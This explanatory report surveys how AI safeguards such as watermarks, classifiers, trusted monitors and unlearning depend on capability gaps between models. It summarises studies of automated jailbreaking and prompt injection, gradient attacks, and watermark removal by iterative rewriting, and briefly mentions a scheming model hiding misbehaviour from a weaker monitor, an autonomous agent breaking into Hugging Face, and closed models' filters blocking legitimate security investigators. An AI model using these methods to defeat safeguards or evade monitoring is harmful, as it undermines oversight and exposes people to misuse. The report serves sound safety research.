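# Capability asymmetry between defender and attacker models as a basis for AI safeguards

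## What it means for a safeguard to depend on a capability gap

Companies that build advanced AI models add safeguards to keep people from using a model to cause harm, or to keep the model from causing harm on its own. Many safeguards work only while attackers lack a model about as capable as the protected one. For example, filtering the questions that reach a company's chatbot prevents little harm if anyone can download an equally good chatbot that has no filter. Such a safeguard depends on a capability gap, a difference in ability between two particular models.

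Four safeguards depend on a capability gap in different ways. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text, images or sound as model-generated. A classifier, also called a filter, is a separate and usually smaller model that flags or blocks dangerous inputs and outputs. A trusted monitor is a weaker model that checks the work of a stronger one. Developers rely on it because they believe it is not secretly pursuing its own goals (scheming). Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or skills from a model.

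### The parties and the basic terms

The developer builds the guarded model and often runs it as a service. A safeguard exists to prevent this model's misuse or misbehaviour, and the attacker wants the harmful result that the safeguard should prevent. The checker, such as a classifier or trusted monitor, inspects the guarded model's inputs or outputs. With a trusted monitor, the attacker may be the guarded model itself, since developers worry that a scheming model could sabotage the work it does for them.

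Human attackers vary a great deal in skill. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, distinguishes ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations whose resources match a model developer's. Weaker groups can benefit from the work of stronger ones. For example, once a professional team has stripped the safeguards from a model and published the result, ordinary users only have to download it.

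An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should stop, such as a harmful request that is disguised or split into innocent-looking pieces. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It can give people some of the stronger model's abilities without access to its parameters.

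### Secrets, position and capability

A defender can hold three advantages over an attacker: a secret, a position and greater capability.

A secret is something the attacker does not know, such as the key that lets a detector recognise a watermark or the parameters of a closed model. A single leak can make it useless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's parameters as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers.

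An attacker benefits separately from knowing a secret and from having a capable model, as an experiment in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) illustrates. Six models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, attacked a filter for AI agents at three levels of knowledge: its general architecture, the exact model and prompt structure behind it, and the exact wording of its list of allowed purposes. The list helped the attackers most. Knowing which model ran the filter added nothing once the attacker knew the filter existed. The filter blocked over 85% of attacks even when the most capable attacker had the full list, and at least 90% in the other scenarios. But the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks, so the result is weak evidence about equally capable models that never refuse.

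Position means control of the place where people use the model. A developer that runs the service can read its logs, check identities, ban accounts and change filters quickly. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, and a developer cannot apply them universally once it has published the weights. Tse and colleagues make the same point about an earlier framework for frontier models in general, which relied on identity checks, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where people deploy a model. Position does not require the best model, since a company with a mediocre one still has its logs, although they cover only activity on its own service.

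A defender has a capability advantage when its model can do things the attacker's model cannot. A competitor's release can end that advantage in a day, even if nobody steals or breaks anything and the defender makes no mistakes.

### How cryptography differs

Cryptography is designed to protect people who have no capability advantage. Cryptographers follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. They also assume an opponent with equal skill and far more computing power, and look for a task they believe will still be infeasible for that opponent.

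An opponent who tries every key of a cipher with a 128-bit key must search 2^128 possibilities, about 3.4 × 10^38. With a billion times more computing power, roughly 2^30, the search would still take as long as a search for a 98-bit key took before. Each extra bit doubles the opponent's search but adds very little work for the user.

The four AI safeguards have no comparable margin. An attacker can use the same abilities that make the guarded model valuable, such as writing well and judging whether a text is good. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions about the attacker's tools, an attacker can remove any strong watermark without the secret key. The attacker in the proof is computationally weaker than the watermarked model, whereas cryptographers, as the paper notes, normally assume a stronger one.

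For most cryptographic schemes, nobody has proved that an attack is infeasible. People believe it is because attempts to find one have failed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its Mythos Preview model found a much faster attack on HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures that had come through two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For HAWK's small key size, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack. The model also made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened version has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, and the full cipher remains unbroken.

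Discussing these results in the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography researcher doubts that more intelligence alone will break ciphers like AES, which were deliberately designed to be messy. The researcher is less confident about public-key systems, which rest on a handful of mathematical problems that too few people have studied closely. More capable attackers can therefore hurt cryptography too, but defenders don't necessarily need a better model than the attacker's to recover. Doubling HAWK's key size, for example, would restore its security whichever side had the better model, though HAWK would lose the efficiency that made it attractive.

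### The parity test

Parity means that attackers can use a model that is about as capable as the guarded one but lacks its safeguards. Evaluators can test any safeguard by assuming parity, keeping the defender's secrets and position the same, and asking what the safeguard would still achieve.

Once the capability gap closes, a sound cipher with a secret key still works as well as it did before. A ban still keeps a user off one company's service, but the user can do the same work elsewhere. Often a safeguard that depends on the gap keeps a modest benefit. AISI notes that users can trivially disable the external safeguards that come with an open-weight model, but that these safeguards still help against accidents and unsophisticated attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes the same distinction in an economic model of release decisions, where removable safeguards deter opportunistic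 misuse but don't affect sophisticated attackers. The strength of this deterrence in practice is unknown, and Commey assumes a value for it.

Parity also arrives at different times for different people. Commey lists several routes to a comparable model, including independent development, theft, leaks, distillation, access through intermediaries and releases by competitors. An attacker needs only one of them to work. If route *j* succeeds at a constant rate λ_j per year, independently of the others, the expected wait for the first success is

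1 / (λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_n) years.

Two routes that would each take two years on average therefore give an expected wait of one year. Treating the routes as independent is a simplification, since a single event, such as a new export rule, could slow several at once. But the formula shows why closing one route may add less time than a developer hopes.

Whether an attacker's model is comparable to the guarded one depends on the task. It may be as good at finding software vulnerabilities but still be unable to carry out an intrusion by itself. The attacker must also be able to run the model. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and Commey points out that the company recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running it. An individual can download such a model long before they can run it on their own hardware.

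### Bypass and substitution

A safeguard can fail in two ways when the gap closes. In a bypass, the attacker defeats the safeguard in order to misuse the guarded model or its output. For example, a student might have a watermarked chatbot write an essay, then have a second program reword it until the detector no longer finds the mark. In a substitution, the attacker uses a comparable model that has no safeguard, as the student would by writing the essay with a downloaded model that adds no watermark.

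In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 of the agent's recorded actions. They first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff then substituted GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, which they ran on their own machines to do the analysis.

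Hugging Face continued the work that the closed models' filters had blocked by switching to an open-weight model, without defeating any filter. A malicious user with similar hardware could have done the same. This single incident is not enough to estimate how often attackers do so, but it shows that an open-weight model was good enough to replace the closed ones for at least one demanding security task.

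A developer can respond to a bypass by improving the safeguard, but that does not prevent substitution. A stricter filter may even lead more people to use the other model.

### Which two models to compare

"The capability gap" can refer to at least three comparisons, and they do not always move together.

One kind of capability gap is between the attacker's model and the guarded model it targets. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) measures this gap as the difference between the two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and finds that jailbreaks succeed much less often once the target outscores the attacker. With this kind of gap, the defender wants the guarded model to be much more capable than the attacker's.

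That preference reverses when the checker is compared with the guarded model, because a checker that is far behind will miss things. Developers still have reasons to accept a weaker checker. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter should take less compute to run than the model it guards, since otherwise the developer could simply use the filter's model in place of the untrusted one. If the filter were equally powerful, someone would also have to make sure that it was safe. Trusted monitors involve a similar trade-off, since developers trust a monitor partly because it is weak.

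The industry-wide capability gap is the difference between the best closed model and the best open-weight model. People usually express it as a lag, the time it takes an open-weight model to match a closed model's level of ability. In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months for cyber skills. The gap indicates what almost any attacker can obtain without theft or special access, but a particular attacker may have more or less than that. A government may have better models than the public does, and a small criminal group may be unable to run the best open-weight model.

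A wider gap can therefore help or hurt the defender, depending on which models are compared. When a developer replaces its model with a much stronger one and keeps the old filter, attackers fall further behind the guarded model, which helps the defender. But the filter falls further behind too, so it is more likely to miss things. When another company publishes a strong open-weight model, attackers catch up, while the gap between the filter and the guarded model stays the same.

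The table applies these distinctions to the four safeguards. The entry for trusted monitors applies when the danger comes from the guarded model itself. Substitution does not matter in that case, because an outsider's access to another model does not change what the guarded model can do inside the developer's systems.

| Safeguard | Gap it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Attacker's model well behind the guarded model; Zhang and colleagues show that even a weaker model can be enough to remove the mark | Both: the attacker rewrites the output, or uses a model that adds no watermark |
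| Classifier | Attacker's model behind the guarded model, and checker not too far behind the guarded model | Both: a disguised request gets past the checker, or the attacker uses a model without one |
| Trusted monitor | Checker far enough behind the guarded model to trust, and close enough to catch it | Bypass: the guarded model hides its misbehaviour from the checker |
| Unlearning | Attacker's other models behind the guarded model as it was before unlearning, on the skill in question | Both: the attacker restores the skill, or uses a model that still has it |

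## How jailbreak success varies with the gap between attacker and target

An attacker can use one model to write jailbreaks that get past the refusals of another, the target. If the capability gap between the two models determines how often this works, a developer can estimate how quickly a released model will become easier to break as attackers' models improve. Panfilov and colleagues measured this relationship across more than 600 attacker-target pairs.

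### The experiment

Twenty-two open-weight models acted as attackers. Safety-trained models usually refuse to help with jailbreaks, so the researchers first trained the attackers further to remove their refusals. This changed each attacker's MMLU-Pro score by at most about four percentage points. The 29 targets, which kept their safety training, were the original versions of the attackers and several closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

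The attackers used four published methods, PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, which imitate the persuasion a human tester might try in conversation. To save money, the researchers used only PAIR and TAP against the closed targets. The attackers made up to 25 attempts at each of the first 50 behaviours in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A separate model judged the replies.

The researchers counted a request as jailbroken if at least one of 25 attempts succeeded, and for each attacker-target pair they kept the result of the most successful method. A success rate of 60% therefore means that the attacker eventually got a harmful answer to 30 of the 50 requests. These rates apply only when nobody stops the attacker, and a company that notices repeated attempts can ban the user long before the twenty-fifth.

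More capable models made better attackers. Their average success rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores (rank correlation above 0.84). Scores on the social-science sections, such as psychology, predicted success better than scores on science and mathematics did. The researchers suspect that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion, which developers rarely test for.

More capable targets were also harder to break. The strongest attacker scored about 0.62 on MMLU-Pro. As targets' scores approached that level, the best success rate any attacker achieved against them declined gradually, and it dropped quickly among targets that scored higher. The pattern held for a second set of requests about catastrophic harms, although attackers succeeded more often on those.

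### The curve and a worked example

To turn this pattern into a curve, Panfilov and colleagues convert each score to a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The capability gap is then

gap = logit(attacker's MMLU-Pro score) − logit(target's MMLU-Pro score).

A negative gap means that the target is ahead. Logits stretch the ends of the scale, so a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 counts for almost five times as much as a rise from 0.20 to 0.30. For each target, the researchers fit a straight line:

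logit(success rate) = k × gap + b

The slope *k* describes how sharply success changes with the gap, and *b* sets the success rate when the two scores are equal. The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages.

Suppose an attacker scores 0.62 (logit 0.49). The gap is 0 against a target that also scores 0.62, and about −0.90 against a target that scores 0.80 (logit 1.39). For Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the fitted values are *k* = 1.54 and *b* = 1.23. If both targets had these values, the logit of the success rate against the first would be 1.23, so the attacker would succeed on 77% of requests. Against the second, the logit would be 1.54 × (−0.90) + 1.23 = −0.16, which corresponds to a success rate of 46%.

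The same calculation with the values for other targets gives very different results:

| Target that supplies *k* and *b* | *k* | *b* | Success at a gap of 0 | Success at a gap of −0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.00 | −3.70 | 2% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.45 | −0.43 | 39% | 15% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.54 | 1.23 | 77% | 46% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2.30 | 2.98 | 95% | 71% |

In every row, the success rate falls when the target becomes more capable than the attacker. But success rates differ more between rows than between the last two columns, so the gap is a poor predictor of the success rate unless the target is also known.

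Four early Llama models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-8B) resisted attacks far better than their test scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety tuning, which later Llama releases did not match. This resistance is evidence that a guarded model can withstand much more capable attackers. But the four models were weak, with Llama-2-13B scoring only about 0.26, so it is unclear whether a far more capable model could refuse as reliably and remain as useful.

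Better attack methods raise the whole curve without changing its slope much. A curve fitted to 2025 methods therefore likely underestimates what the same attacker could do with later methods.

### How well the curve fits

On average, the straight lines explain about 64% of the variation in logit success. They explain around 80% for several Qwen targets, but only 41% to 52% for the three Llama-2 models and 44% to 55% for four closed models (Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and o4-mini). All the attackers were weaker than o3, so any estimate from its curve for an equally capable attacker is an extrapolation.

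The size of the gap is also uncertain for closed targets. The researchers themselves tested the open-weight models, without step-by-step reasoning, but took the closed models' scores from an outside evaluator or the developers' documents. If those tests allowed step-by-step reasoning, part of the measured gap comes from the difference in testing conditions.

Success rates also depend on the grader. In *AMT-X* (2026), a small test of 42 attacks on six models, between 97.6% and 100% of attacks succeeded under lenient grading. The rate dropped by 19 to 33 percentage points when the grader required complete, real and usable detail. Some of the variation between targets may also come from the judge. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that automated judges make different mistakes with different targets, in one case counting a model's neatly structured refusals as compliance.

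### The forecast for human testers

Developers often pay people to look for jailbreaks before a release. To predict how often these testers will succeed, Panfilov and colleagues treat a human as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 and apply the median curve across targets, leaving out the four early Llama models. The predicted success rate falls as target models exceed that score.

Small differences in score change the forecast a lot near the top of the scale. With the Llama-3.3-70B values, a human would succeed on about 51% of requests against a target scoring 0.95, but on only about 8% against one scoring 0.99. A small error in either score, or a few wrong answers in the test's answer key, could therefore change the forecast considerably.

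The forecast also assumes that a person attacks about as well as a model with the same test score, and that future developers will invest about as much in safety training as the typical developer in the sample. The most doubtful assumption is that human ability stays fixed. People apply what they learn from one success to the next request, whereas the four methods start over with each request. A human tester can also use a capable model as an assistant, and then the human's own test score no longer reflects the attacker's ability.

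Later results fit the forecast, although they concern prompt injection, a related attack in which an outsider hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on human-written attacks from a 2025 public competition, and none worked. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from the same competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But people wrote these attacks for older models, and might do better if they worked directly on a new one.

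### Models as automated attackers

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind more recently tested how attack success depends on both the attacking model and the target model. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses software tools for a user while an attacker tries to make it perform an unrelated action. Sixteen copies of the attacking model shared notes and their best attempts. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which they succeeded within 150 attempts.

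| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |

The strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, was the most successful against every target. When it was the target, the three weaker Gemini models never succeeded, and three open-weight attackers, including Kimi K3, succeeded in at most about 3% of scenarios. This matches the general shape of the earlier curve, since attackers far behind the target rarely or never succeeded.

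The success rate also depends heavily on the target's training. When each model attacked itself, so that the gap was zero, the success rate was 83% for Gemini 3.6 Flash but 13% for Gemini 4 Argon. Kimi K3 does well on standard capability tests, yet even the weakest attacker jailbroke it in 91% of scenarios.

Gemini 4 Argon's success rate against itself rose from 13% to 34% when it was allowed up to 320 attempts instead of 150. Learning between scenarios helped even more. Gemini 4 Argon broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66% of scenarios when it worked from a fixed list of strategies, and in 95% when it started with an empty list and added each strategy it discovered. The four methods in the 2025 study did not learn between scenarios, so their success rates may understate what a persistent attacker can achieve.

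The percentages do not directly predict real-world harm. The researchers switched off the Gemini models' external defences and chose actions that were mostly harmless in themselves, so extensive security knowledge gave a model no special reason to refuse.

Reasoning models can also carry out jailbreaks in the narrower sense. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four of them written instructions, then had each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models without further human help. For 68 of 70 harmful requests (97%), at least one attacker got an answer with the highest harm rating from at least one target. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, the most compliant target gave such answers to about 4% of them.

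The 97% figure combines all the pairings, and results varied widely between them. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the requests, but Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or became confused about its role and began trying to prevent the jailbreak. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave answers with the highest harm grade to 90% of requests, compared with 3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The attackers' own safety training sometimes made them stop, so versions without refusals might have done better.

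### Attack skill that a general test misses

Qwen3's failure illustrates a weakness in using MMLU-Pro to measure attackers. The test measures knowledge and reasoning, but an attacker also has to hide its purpose, stay in role and learn from refusals. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework could fail if someone trained a weak model to be a much stronger attacker. They were somewhat reassured that earlier specialised attackers often did poorly against new targets.

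OpenAI has since trained a specialised attacker, GPT-Red, that does work against new targets. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and rewarded it for successfully attacking a varied group of defending models, which were trained at the same time to resist it. This training used about as much compute as the equivalent stage for OpenAI's recent main models. GPT-Red found more successful attacks against GPT-5.1 than human testers or GPT-5.5 with the same tools. On a harder set of tasks, GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress.

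GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and continued to practise general skills during training, so the two models would probably score similarly on a broad test. The formula would then wrongly predict similar success rates for them. An attacker with enough computing power could exploit this by training a model that scores well below the target on general tests but is much better at breaking it than those scores suggest.

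At present this kind of training also helps defenders. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red's success rate in the competition scenarios then fell below 4%. GPT-5.6 did less well on attacks and types of task that the developers had held out of its training, where it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. According to Kurakin and colleagues, most researchers who build adaptive attackers do not release them because they could be misused. A developer may therefore have a better attacker for testing than outsiders do, even when outsiders can download models of similar general ability.

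A more capable target is harder to break on average, but it may be weak against attacks that exploit its newer abilities. Fortune (2025) described a technique that uses a model's step-by-step reasoning to hide a harmful request, with success rates above 80% in some tests. Longer reasoning had previously appeared to make models better at refusing.

### Attacks that rely on computing power

Gradient-based attacks don't need a capable attacker model. They use the target's parameters to calculate which changes to an input will make a harmful answer more likely, so they depend on access to those parameters and on computing power, not persuasion. The capability gap therefore gives little protection against these attacks. Panfilov and colleagues left them out of their study of the gap, but noted that they are typically more effective than attacks written by models.

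*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared attack and defence by computing power. The models had 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters and were mostly trained for simple classification tasks such as recognising spam. The attacks, some of them gradient-based, added text to an input to make the model misclassify it. The defence was adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and then train it on the examples that fooled it.

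Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, one model was easier to fool than another with about a fiftieth as many parameters. Adversarial training had a clearer effect, with five rounds reducing attack success from over 90% to under 20% on several tasks.

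The researchers then calculated how much computing power an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender uses more for training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relationship is roughly a straight line with a slope below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker needs only twice as much computing power when the defender uses four times as much. If both sides quadruple their computing power, the attacker's success rate rises above 2%.

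This was true for every model size in the study, but attackers had to use more resources relative to the defender as models got larger. If that trend continued, defence would eventually take fewer resources than attack. The evidence is limited because most tests used small classifiers and a single type of defence. The training also generalised poorly to attacks that placed text at the start of the input instead of the end.

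Howe and colleagues measure the resources each side spends, while the capability-gap curve is based on the relative capabilities of the models they use. A developer with a large capability lead could still become more vulnerable to an attacker who has the resources to make many more attempts. Spending can also favor the developer, as when OpenAI spent heavily on GPT-Red to protect GPT-5.6.

Gradient-based attacks therefore threaten open-weight targets most. An attacker without a closed model's parameters can develop an attack on an open-weight model and hope it also works on the closed one. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) cites a large competition in which attacks often failed to transfer from open-weight to frontier models. Citing the same study, Kurakin and colleagues add that these methods work less well on larger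 and newer models.

However, capable models can improve gradient-based attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents that ran their own experiments designed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Against an open-weight safety classifier, the new algorithms succeeded up to 80% of the time on a set of dangerous requests, while the older ones reached at most 50%. Access to capable models can therefore help an attacker even when the final attack doesn't use one.

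### What happens to a model after release

A deployed model's capability stays the same unless the developer updates it, while the models available to attackers keep improving. For a target that scores 0.80 and has the Llama-3.3-70B values, the curve gives a success rate of 46% for an attacker scoring 0.62, 77% for one scoring 0.80, and 92% for one scoring 0.90. With the Llama-2-13B values, the rate rises from 1% to only about 5% over the same range of attackers. Strong safety training can therefore keep a model hard to break long after attackers have caught up with it, at least against the conversational methods the curve covers.

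Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest their deployed models whenever a much stronger open-weight model comes out. If the test finds new weaknesses, the developer of a closed model can retrain it, add filters or withdraw it. But downloaded copies of an open-weight model keep their original safety training, which has to withstand every later attacker.

The curve predicts that jailbreaks succeed most often when the attacker model is at least as capable as the target. At that point, the attacker model can often do the harmful task itself, so a jailbreak adds little. A jailbreak adds most when the target is much more capable, so for a developer worried about misuse, the success rate at negative gaps matters more than the rate at parity. Prompt injection is an exception because the attacker usually wants to control an agent that has access to someone else's files or accounts,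 and a downloaded model cannot provide that access.

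## Watermarks and attackers who can rewrite text

A watermark helps people check whether a particular company's model wrote a text. An attacker can request the text openly, without a jailbreak, and then try to remove the watermark by rewriting the text on their own computer, where the company cannot see their attempts or ban them. The watermark therefore has to survive whatever rewriting the attacker's own tools can do.

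### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random. KGW, a watermark that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, alters this draw:

1. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and the remaining tokens.
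2. It slightly raises the probability of every green token, then draws the next token.
3. It makes a new split at the next position, where the preceding tokens are different.
4. Later, a detector with the same key recreates the green list at each position and counts the green tokens in the text.

People who write without the key use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The detector measures how far a text departs from chance with a z-score:

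z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *G* is the number of green ones, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens minus the number expected by chance, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

Suppose the green list contains half the vocabulary and a text has 200 tokens. A human text would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A watermarked text with 140 green tokens has a z-score of 40 / 7.1, or about 5.7, which a human text would reach roughly once in 100 million times. If someone rewrites the watermarked text and 112 green tokens remain, the z-score falls to about 1.7. A university that treated 1.7 as proof would wrongly accuse about one in 20 honest students, whose texts would score that high by chance.

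The rewriter in this example could weaken the watermark without identifying the green tokens. Each green list depends on the tokens before it, so changing one word also changes the lists at the next few positions, where the detector then finds about as many green tokens as it would in unwatermarked text.

Longer watermarked texts are easier to identify. If 70% of a text's T tokens are green, the z-score is 0.4 × √T, which gives 2.8 for 50 tokens, 5.7 for 200 and 11.3 for 800.

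SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, works on a similar principle but does not raise the probability of any word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the key and the preceding words replace the random number generator normally used to pick each word. The model is as likely as before to choose "grey" over "overcast", but someone with the key can check whether a long series of word choices matches the key. Google tested the method on live traffic to its Gemini models and found no significant change in users' ratings.

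Google has marked Gemini's text this way since 2024, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). Anthropic now uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2 as supporting the watermark, but six older ones may not mark text reliably when a user changes the sampling settings.

Both kinds of watermark need places where several words would fit equally well. "2 + 2 =" has only one good continuation, so the software can't leave a trace there. Computer code and short factual answers therefore carry weaker watermarks than essays.

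### The impossibility theorem

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong watermarks. A weak watermark survives a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of word swaps. A strong one survives anything an attacker with realistic computing power can do, unless the attacker makes the output much worse. Their theorem rules out strong watermarks if the attacker has two tools:

- A quality oracle scores how well any text answers the original prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1.
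- A perturbation oracle makes a small random change to a text, such as replacing a phrase. It may often do damage, but with at least some fixed probability the new version is as good as the old one.

The attacker starts with the watermarked text and makes a random change. If the quality oracle scores the result at least as high as the original, the attacker keeps it. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and tries again. Repeating this produces a random walk through the set of good answers.

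The attacker does not have to preserve the meaning of the text. A student who wants a good grade can accept a different essay that would earn the same grade. Many such essays must be unmarked, because a detector that flagged a large share of all good essays would also flag the work of many honest writers. The attacker makes every change without using the watermark key, so after enough changes the essay's word choices are unrelated to the key.

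For this to work, the walk must be able to get from any good answer to any other by passing only through good answers (a property called irreducibility), and it must not be stuck in a fixed cycle. The probability of ending at any particular text then eventually stops depending on where the walk began. The number of steps this takes is called the mixing time.

If the detector wrongly flags a share *f* of unmarked texts, the attacker's success rate under the basic version of the theorem is about (1 − *f*) / 2, or 45% when *f* is 10%. The rate is halved because this version assumes the walk behaves well only when it starts from a text of at least median quality. If the walk also behaves well from worse starting points, the success rate in this example approaches 90%. An attacker without the key cannot expect to do better, since the detector flags 10% of unmarked texts anyway. The number of changes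 the attacker has to try is proportional to the mixing time divided by the probability that a change preserves quality.

Zhang and colleagues argue that hiding a watermark and removing it both require a prompt with more than one good answer. If there is only one, the attacker has no other good answer to move to, but the developer can't add a watermark either.

The researchers also expect more capable models to help attackers. In a thought experiment, a user keeps adding arbitrary conditions to a request until only one good answer meets them all. A model able to find that answer would have no choices left in which to hide a watermark. Models in 2023 could not follow such instructions, and the researchers did not use this method in their attack.

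### Why a weaker model can be enough

The attacker's model must judge text and suggest small edits, but it doesn't have to write a good essay from scratch. Most of its suggestions can be bad, just as a poor writer who recognises good prose could propose ten replacements for a phrase and keep the only one that works.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B, which wrote 200-token continuations of news articles. T5-XL, a weaker model that fills in missing phrases, proposed the edits, and a small model trained on human preferences judged them. The attack lowered the average z-score of three watermarks below 1.645, the level that 5% of unmarked texts exceed. GPT-4 then compared the original and edited texts on a scale from −1 (strong preference for the original) to +1 (strong preference for the edited version).

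| Watermark | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | GPT-4's average preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram, a version of KGW designed to withstand a limited number of edits | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| EXP, which leaves word probabilities unchanged | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

When T5-XL wrote the articles by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version in all 40 cases. T5-XL could therefore help remove a watermark from text it was far too weak to write. The evidence is imperfect, however, because GPT-3.5, which is more capable than Llama-2-7B, sometimes made the final quality check, and because GPT-4's preferences cover only texts on which the attack had succeeded.

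### How well the attack works in practice

The theorem does not establish how long the walk takes or how good real quality judges are. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) measured both, using watermarked text from the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

To measure how quickly the walk loses traces of its starting point, they took two answers to the same prompt and repeatedly edited one of them, making up to 1,000 changes when editing single words and up to 100 when rewriting whole documents. A language model then had to identify which answer the edited text came from. If the walk had mixed fully, the model would have done no better than chance. Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly in about 99% of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models resolved the remaining cases.

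This is good evidence that the walk does not mix fully within a realistic number of steps, but an attacker does not need full mixing. A story can lose the watermark in its word choices and still keep the plot and characters that make it easy to trace. In the same study, rewriting one sentence at a time removed one of the watermarks from 75% of texts, even though walks of that kind always remained traceable.

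Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that an attacker can always get from one good text to another through good intermediate versions. Turning a good science-fiction story into a good fantasy story by small edits would probably produce a muddled mixture along the way, which a strict judge would reject. An attacker could avoid this by making larger edits or tolerating a temporary drop in quality.

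The quality judges were unreliable. The researchers tested automatic judges against human comparisons of 795 edited texts with their originals. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, achieved an F1 score of 77%, a measure that penalizes both wrong approvals and missed good edits. Running it at every step would have cost too much, so the attacks used a cheaper judge that scored 70%. According to the human annotators, about a third of the edits this judge approved had made the text worse, and such errors accumulate over a long walk.

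Across three watermarks and seven ways of editing, the attacks removed the mark from 26% of texts on average. After human reviewers excluded texts that had become worse, the success rate was about 10%. An attacker would not choose an editing method at random, though, so the best method for each watermark is more informative than the average:

| Watermark | Best editing method after human review | Mark removed | Mark removed and quality preserved |
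|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | Replacing short phrases | 32% | 23% |
| SIR, which chooses favoured words by the meaning of the preceding text | Rewriting one sentence at a time | 75% | 49% |
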